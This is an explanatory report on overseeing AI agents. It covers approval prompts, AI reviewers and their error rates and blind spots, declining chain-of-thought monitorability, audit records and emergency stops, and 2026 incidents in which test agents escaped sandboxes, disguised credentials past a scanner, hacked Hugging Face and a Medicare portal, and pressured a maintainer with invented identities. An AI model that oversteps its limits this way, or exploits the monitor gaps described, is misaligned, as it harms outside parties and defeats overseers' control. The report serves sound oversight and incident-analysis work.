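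There is fairly good evidence that requiring human approval for every action works badly, although Yan's participants blocked most of the overreach this way. Approval may still be useful for a few important actions. None of these experiments tested a manager who receives three requests a day, each for a large and unusual purchase.

It is much less clear that people keep watching. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as a sign of active monitoring, but this is an average across users and does not show that the people who turned on automatic approval were the ones interrupting. Users interrupted most often to give Claude missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.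 Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the figures do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

Even an attentive person may not notice trouble in time, because the median turn lasts 45 seconds and many turns end before a supervisor has worked out what the agent is doing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or extra items slipped into a shopping basket. Its 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and could pause the recording or skip through it. Participants avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often.

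This is some evidence for supervision, but Operator was chosen because it already avoided many of the manipulations, and participants avoided others by abandoning the task. Participants also noticed less when watching the agent, reporting no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the alternatives. A manager watching a purchasing agent could likewise check its chosen supplier carefully but miss a better one.

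The final condition, that a supervisor can undo what has happened, holds for most actions if only 0.8% are irreversible. Interrupting these actions late wastes some work. But a late interruption can't recover a non-refundable deposit, and interruption works only if the agent stops. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

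Interruption is therefore reasonable for reversible work that a competent person is actively watching, while irreversible actions still need approval. This division is an inference from the weaknesses of each method, since none of these studies compared the two on the same task.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also bring in a person by asking a question. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, and only 11% to seek approval for an action.

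A good question is one the principal can answer using knowledge the agent lacks. If the usual filters are out of stock, the purchasing agent could ask whether to buy a more expensive type or wait until Thursday. The manager can answer this more easily than a request to run a command, because she knows how urgently the workshop needs filters. This may also be why Claude Code's users reject plans so much more often than individual actions.

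This method depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. An agent has no reason to ask if it is confidently wrong or has mistaken a supplier's planted text for an instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Software outside the agent can call a person even when the agent sees no problem. Claude Code does this after its AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Questions also take up the manager's time. If 30 agents each ask five questions a day and each answer takes two minutes, she will spend five hours a day answering them.

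### Making better use of a reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects several ways to keep reviewers engaged. Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. For example, the manager could choose between three quotes before learning which one the agent prefers. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch. The reviewer could then see that the agent split the purchase of the $8,000 machine part into two $4,000 orders, which look ordinary in separate prompts. A firm can also require a second person to check the most consequential actions.

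Mondaq recommends random checks outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which work will be checked. It also recommends a stop procedure for agents that the organisation will back even if the alarm turns out to be false. Both are sensible, but the commentary reports no trial of either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that vary when a checkpoint appears and what it shows, and measure how many errors people catch and how tired of the prompts they become.

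A firm can run a small version of this experiment by slipping deliberately bad orders into the manager's queue, making sure that none can reach a supplier, and counting how many she refuses. Twenty such orders would give only a rough estimate. If she refused 12, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. Even that would show that she was doing much better than Anthropic's testers, and the firm could use the estimate instead of assuming that she catches 70% of errors.

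## AI reviewers and activity records

The firm's 30 agents send 1,200 requests a day, far more than the manager can check. A policy engine is fast enough, but it can't tell whether "workshop maintenance" is the true reason for an order. An AI reviewer can keep up with the volume and also interpret each request. For example, it could read the manager's message asking for "enough filters for the weekend" and judge whether an order for 400 matches that request.

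Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to use a separate model as the reviewer. The agent doing the work has been optimised to finish its task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. With their reviewer switched on, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the agent's permissions stay the same.

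### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It replaces most permission prompts, 93% of which users were accepting anyway. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the software decides:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can block an action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
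2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder need no review. People can inspect and reverse these edits through version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents. The first stage gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
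5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person starts receiving prompts again.

The last step works only if a person is there. In the original design, an unattended session ended when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. An action also does not run if the reviewer returns no verdict.

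In auto mode, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, where planted instructions are most likely to appear. This means the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If a purchasing agent worked this way, the reviewer would see a $3,000 order but not the supplier's quote, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the price. Anthropic tested two alternatives. The reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

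Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent but appear where a user's message normally would, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Auto mode reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, its actions as it works, and the finished work and report at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the parent agent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

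Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't order until I've seen the quotes". The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision, so a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### What the error rates mean

A reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured both before release.

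| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives among 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

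Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and these rates apply. The reviewer would let through

10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous actions

and block

9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones.

It would stop about 48 actions, and roughly five out of six would be harmless. If the true false-negative rate is between 9% and 30%, it would let through about one to three dangerous actions.

The first stage alone would miss only 0.7 dangerous actions but block about 849 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about 809 more harmless actions and one more dangerous one. If each false block required an $8 review, the second stage would be worth adding unless the extra dangerous action cost the firm more than about $6,200. In auto mode, a false block usually leads only to a retry, so the break-even loss is much lower.

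In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A reviewer could similarly treat a request to "sort out the filter shortage" as permission to buy 400 filters. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

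### Outside tests and later versions

The first independent evaluation found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. But the reviewer also let through 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so these rates do not predict ordinary use. They suggest that the reviewer is weakest when people give vague instructions, which is also when a firm would most want the agent's actions checked.

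Anthropic has since changed the reviewer and tested it again. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to paid testers, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed, so having people check everything it approved would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The comparison did not measure false positives, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than an action the user may partly have authorised.

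For Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks devising attacks on the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users or their tasks.

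Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which uses a reviewer. Without the reviewer, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. The reviewer in Codex made a clearer difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

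*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past the later version in most of a small number of trials and argues that users should rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and the network.

OpenAI's reviewer has a similar blind spot to Anthropic's. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and the reviewer sees only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

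### When a block is not a refusal

A low false-negative rate doesn't show that a reviewer works, because a reviewer that gives the same answer every time can achieve one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers follow authorisation or merely react to actions that look risky. It paired each action with four sets of evidence, two that permitted it and two that did not. For example, a refund might be valid under a current delegation but forbidden once that delegation was revoked. A reviewer that approved everything or rejected everything would get half the cases wrong.

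Two of the eight AI reviewers tested were right in all 160 cases. Another, designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because an unauthorised refund doesn't contain anything harmful.

When asked to explain its decisions in a set format, one small model stopped all 80 forbidden actions but allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. In 58 of the forbidden cases, the model gave an answer that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the action by default. Forcing the model to use the right format raised the number of permitted actions it allowed to 71. In repeated runs of the corrected version, up to six forbidden actions got through.

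A firm that counts only blocked actions would have rated the broken reviewer as perfect. It should record failed reviews separately and test the reviewer on legitimate orders as well as bad ones. Adding a second reviewer can also do more harm than good. In a harder test based on access-control rules, a second reviewer corrected the first one's single wrong approval but rejected 171 legitimate requests.

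### Monitoring long tasks

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss what they add up to, as when the purchasing agent splits one purchase into two orders.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack. The public contest it was working on took entries on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past it. Earlier models had usually given up at such barriers.

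OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows its whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects an attempt to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no miss rate or false-positive rate, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way on each replay. The replay is weaker evidence than the tests of auto mode, though it concerns a harder problem.

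### Five dimensions of monitoring

A firm has choices to make besides how many actions to review together. Tomašev and colleagues describe five dimensions of monitoring, each with a lighter and a more intensive option. The examples in the table apply them to the purchasing agent.

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome: check that the right filters arrived | Process: follow each quote, order and payment |
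| Observability | Indirect: look for changes in the stock system | Direct: get status updates from the agent |
| Transparency | Black-box: see only what goes in and comes out | White-box: also inspect the agent's reasoning and memory |
| Privacy | Full disclosure: the agent shows all its data | Cryptographic: the agent proves a result without showing the data |
| Topology | Direct: monitor only the agent the firm appointed | Transitive: use signed reports about its sub-agents |

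More intensive monitoring isn't always more reliable. Direct updates are more detailed, but the agent writes them itself, while the stock system's record of a delivery comes from someone else. Process monitoring is worth the extra effort for long or critical tasks, and for tasks where the method matters as much as the result.

The cryptographic option uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. A supplier's agent could prove that it had applied the agreed discount formula to its costs without disclosing them, but the proof would not show that the cost figures were accurate.

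### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may discover a plan before any action looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stated that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The method depends on the text reflecting what the model is doing, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that the text does not always do so.

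In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this evidence had become less dependable in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The system card, the safety document published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI measured it under ordinary conditions and while encouraging the model to evade monitoring.

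Forkast reports that a measure of a model's ability to control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, but a model with more control over what it writes may also be better at leaving things out.

OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI reports no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, and says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. The results therefore show that monitoring has become less reliable, but they don't show that the model misbehaves more.

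Part of the concern is Astra's design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation that never appears as text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable.

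Auto mode never reads the agent's reasoning, so this decline does not directly affect its verdicts. But the decline matters for actions that look harmless on their own, such as an order from a supplier that the purchasing agent chose for a bad reason. Only the agent's reasoning might reveal the problem. A firm that relies on reasoning to catch such cases should retest its monitor whenever the vendor changes the model.

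### Signed reports along a chain

A firm often can't monitor every agent in a chain of delegation. Suppose its purchasing agent hires a logistics company's agent, which hires a courier's agent. The firm has no contract with the courier, and the logistics company may not want to reveal which courier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the next one and send a signed report up the chain. The logistics agent would check the courier's work and include a signed summary of it in its own report to the purchasing agent.

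The signature proves who wrote the summary and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the summary is true. The firm is relying on the logistics agent's ability to monitor the courier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify each agent's monitoring.

Reliability falls as the chain gets longer. If each report is correct with probability r, and errors are independent, the probability that all n reports are correct is

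rⁿ.

If each report in a four-link chain is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are correct about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten links, the figure is about 60%. For the four-link chain to reach 95%, each report would need to be correct about 98.7% of the time. If the errors are not independent, for example because the same model writes every report, the figure for four links can be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The firm can rely less on the summaries by asking for the original records behind a random sample of them.

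### What a record must contain

After a disputed purchase, the firm needs to establish who authorised what. A list of completed orders can't settle this. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling agents' actions, points out that without complete decision records nobody can later establish which request the system evaluated or which clauses of the policy applied. AgentBound's signed receipts, which Kaul and colleagues designed, cover the rules behind each decision. Where people and AI reviewers also make decisions, the firm needs to know what they saw. For each order, the record should therefore include:

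- the supplier, items, price and time, with their actual values
- the principal, and every delegation that connects the principal to the agent that placed the order
- the version of the rules in force and the rule that decided the matter
- the AI reviewer's model and version, the material it received and its verdict
- the name of any person who approved the order, and what the prompt told them
- whether the order went out and what happened to it

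The reviewer's entry matters because an auditor can rerun a written rule but can't count on a model to give the same answer twice. The model may also have changed since the decision. Anthropic first ran auto mode's reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but now lists Sonnet 5 as the default and lets users choose another model. In most sessions, the only reason given for a block is the name of the rule the reviewer matched. An investigator would then know, for example, that the reviewer had classed an action as a data leak, but not why.

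The agent should not be able to change the record. Auto mode's reviewer blocks attempts to write to the session's transcript, but the reviewer makes mistakes, so it shouldn't be the only protection. Keeping a copy where the agent has no access is safer.

A complete record provides oversight only if someone reads it. If ten entries in a log of 10,000 are dangerous, a person who reads 100 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. Reading only the blocked actions doesn't help, because the AI reviewer has already stopped those. Reading every irreversible action that went ahead is a better use of the time. If these make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, there would be about 80 to read. A smaller random sample of the rest could catch other kinds of mistakes.

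The reviewer also has to read the records while the firm can still cancel an order, and needs the power to cancel it and stop the agent from placing another.

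## Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

Once someone notices that the purchasing agent is placing bad orders, the firm can pause it, revoke its authority, end its process or undo what it has done. Any one of these can succeed while the others fail.

| Action | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The agent takes no new steps until someone resumes it | Orders already on their way, and sub-agents that run separately |
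| Revoke its authority | Systems that check its credentials refuse its requests | The agent itself, which may look for another way to finish its task |
| End its process | The software stops running | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs on other machines, and anyone holding a copy of its credentials |
| Undo its effects | The firm cancels orders and recovers payments | The agent, which may place the same orders again |

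Suppose the manager ends the purchasing agent's process at 10:00. The tools agent that the purchasing agent appointed keeps buying, because it runs on another machine with its own credential and an $8,000 budget. A $4,500 deposit cleared at 9:58, so only the supplier can return it.

The firm should usually revoke the agent's authority first. If the revocation covers the whole chain of delegation, it also blocks sub-agents that the firm has lost track of. Pausing the agent next preserves its memory and its list of unfinished work, which the firm needs in order to find and cancel the bad orders. Ending the process instead may erase both. But if the agent is attacking other systems, the firm should cut it off immediately, even if some evidence is lost.

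A sudden stop can do damage too. If the agent has cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed the replacement, stopping it leaves the workshop without filters. Someone has to check for half-finished work after every stop.

### How much a slow stop costs

The firm's exposure is the loss that a faulty agent can cause before it stops:

exposure = actions per minute × loss per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to revoke).

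Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a stock file and starts ordering the wrong drill bits, 20 orders a minute at $80 each. After returns and fees, the firm loses $50 per order. An alert reaches the manager after eight minutes, she takes three minutes to decide, and the revocation takes one minute to work. The exposure is

20 × $50 × 12 = $12,000.

The policy engine allows all 240 orders. Each is far below the $2,000 approval threshold, and together they cost $19,200, which is just within the weekly limit of $20,000.

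Instant revocation would save only $1,000 here, while halving the detection time would save $4,000. But revocation can take much longer than a minute. If suppliers accept the agent's token until it expires, and it has an hour left, the total time rises to 71 minutes and the exposure to $71,000. The weekly limit, if enforced, would stop the orders after 250 of them and a loss of $12,500, even if nobody noticed the problem.

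The formula assumes a steady rate and a typical loss. It gives too low a figure if the agent appoints sub-agents that make the same mistake, or if one action does far more harm than the rest. The loss must also be expressed in money, which is hard to do if the agent has sent a confidential drawing to the wrong company.

### Controls that reduce exposure

Each control below reduces a different part of the calculation. The last column shows the loss in the drill-bit example if the firm uses only that control.

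| Control | What it reduces | Loss, down from $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 5 orders a minute | Actions per minute | $3,000 |
| Spending cap of $4,000 a day | Total number of actions, by blocking orders after the 50th | $2,500 |
| Circuit breaker that trips within a minute | Minutes to detect and decide | $2,000 |
| Ten-minute delay before each order goes out | Minutes in which orders take effect | $2,000 |
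| Rollback that recovers 70% of each loss | Loss per action | $3,600 |

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops an agent automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold, such as more than 15 orders in a minute. It acts as fast as the agent does because it doesn't wait for a person. However, it catches only the kind of problem it measures, so a limit on orders per minute would never stop an agent that places one bad order an hour.

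With delayed execution, the firm holds each order for a while before sending it. If the hold is ten minutes and the whole response takes 12, the firm can still cancel the last ten minutes of orders. This works only if the firm can recognise a bad order while holding it. If the first warning is a call from a supplier, the delay postpones that call by ten minutes too, and just as many bad orders go out.

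Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for files and databases that the firm controls, if the firm has kept copies or a log of changes. But restoring a 9:00 copy of the stock records would also erase deliveries that staff entered at 9:30. The firm can't reverse a purchase on its own. It has to ask the supplier for a refund, and the supplier may refuse or charge a fee.

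### The cost of false alarms

The circuit breaker saves $10,000 each time the agent goes wrong in this way. If that happens once every two years, it saves an average of $5,000 a year. But it may also trip on a legitimate burst of orders, such as when the firm equips a new workshop. If each false alarm costs $200 in delays and staff time, one a week would cost $10,400 a year, and the breaker saves money overall only if there are fewer than 25 a year.

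The firm could raise the threshold, but a breaker set at 25 orders a minute would miss the drill-bit fault. Making each false alarm less disruptive is often better. Instead of revoking every credential and cancelling every order, the breaker could pause the agent and prompt the manager to confirm. She can then restart a legitimate job within minutes. If the alarms are nearly always false, though, approval fatigue may lead her to restart the agent without checking.

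### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Stock traders let software trade at high speed long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, updated its order-routing software but left old code on one of its eight servers. When the market opened, that server did not register when customer orders had been filled and kept sending more orders to fill them. According to the 2013 order against Knight from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

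Knight was slow to detect the fault and made it worse when it responded. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to them too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm acquired several billion dollars' worth of positions, so an enforced limit would probably have stopped the trading almost at once. Efforts to undo the trades also mostly failed, because the exchange cancelled those in only six stocks.

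The SEC had adopted its market-access rule in 2010, before these losses. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits
- block orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates
- restrict trading systems to authorised people
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades
- keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions
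- review the controls at least once a year, with a yearly certification by the chief executive

Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule. Its losses show that an automated decision-maker can ruin a firm before staff understand what is happening, so limits have to work without staff intervening. They also show that a legal duty to have such limits doesn't ensure that the limits work. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because Knight's software followed fixed instructions, whereas AI agents in several 2026 incidents looked for another route when something blocked them.

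### Three incidents in 2026

The three incidents below happened during tests, and the agents lacked safeguards that publicly released models normally have. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, but better evidence of how long organisations take to notice and stop an agent's unauthorised actions.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK AI Security Institute |
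|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Solve cybersecurity exercises in an isolated environment | Research public spending on medicine | Solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access |
| Unauthorised activity | Intrusion on 11–13 July, after earlier breaches inside OpenAI | 19 June, Australian time | 25–28 July |
| When the tester noticed | 19 July, after missing earlier signs | 11 August | 28 July |
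| Who stopped it | Hugging Face responded to the intrusion; OpenAI later stopped the tests | No recorded intervention | The Institute, within an hour of the alert |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

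OpenAI reports that it had a chance to stop the agents two weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They found that the agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In terms of the exposure formula, OpenAI detected the problem but made the wrong decision about it.

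By 5 July, the agents had disabled the internal service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day. Revoking credentials had cut off the access OpenAI knew about, but agents under test were still looking for other ways to get the answers.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to the intrusion itself. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. It received its own alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about a separate attack on its systems. Staff began stopping the tests 334 minutes later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had gained deeper access to those systems and created a new administrator account. A delay of that length would cost the firm in the drill-bit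 example $334,000 if it had no spending limit.

Besides stopping the tests, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

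OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. It is building tools that can halt every test of a given type, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. If both 30-minute periods ran in full, a purchasing agent making 20 bad orders a minute could cost a firm $60,000 before anyone had to pause it, so a firm with faster agents still needs automatic limits.

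OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, but the company made that judgement after it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the slow response on 19 July.

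The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, and no AI reviewer checked the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the same software and instructions that Codex users get could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the test to below 1% of its original level. OpenAI also found that its AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. If these results hold up, the usual safeguards would have prevented much of the damage. However, the results come only from OpenAI, which was running its most capable agents without these safeguards.

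### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

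The task did not require access to anything private, and the first institute's refusal clearly showed that the data was out of scope. A person doing the same research would probably have asked for permission or reported that the figures were unavailable.

Nobody appears to have noticed the breach while it was happening. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while searching past activity for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The search covered billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age, but the breach had happened almost eight weeks earlier, so the search came too late to stop it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

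After the discovery, OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026). It sent the email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The exposure formula leaves out this kind of delay, but even after an agent stops, the organisation it broke into remains open to other attackers until someone tells it what to fix.

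OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unplanned way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had allowed it to report another intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but Kwon's figure measures how quickly OpenAI told the state government, not how quickly it stopped the agent.

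Infobae also reports, prematurely, that Australia will make AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they only call for officials to consider compulsory reporting and set no rule or start date. The government released the recommendations without the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what the review concluded about the failure to detect the agent.

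### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

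In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had not specifically told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The agents could affect anyone they could reach online, and the testers had assumed limits on their authority without stating them.

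The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. AISI stopped the agents much faster than OpenAI did, but it took about three days to notice the unauthorised activity.

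Ending a run did not remove what its agent had left online. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. To clean up, AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted much of this material, and contact the people the agents had approached.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Some runs also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents in other runs misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It planned an independent review with METR and began checking its past tests for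 similar behaviour it might have missed.

AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives agents internet access, and is adding controls on which parts of the internet they can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. This should help more than a faster shutdown, because an instant shutdown would have cut only an hour from AISI's three-day delay.

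## Dividing oversight among several independent parties

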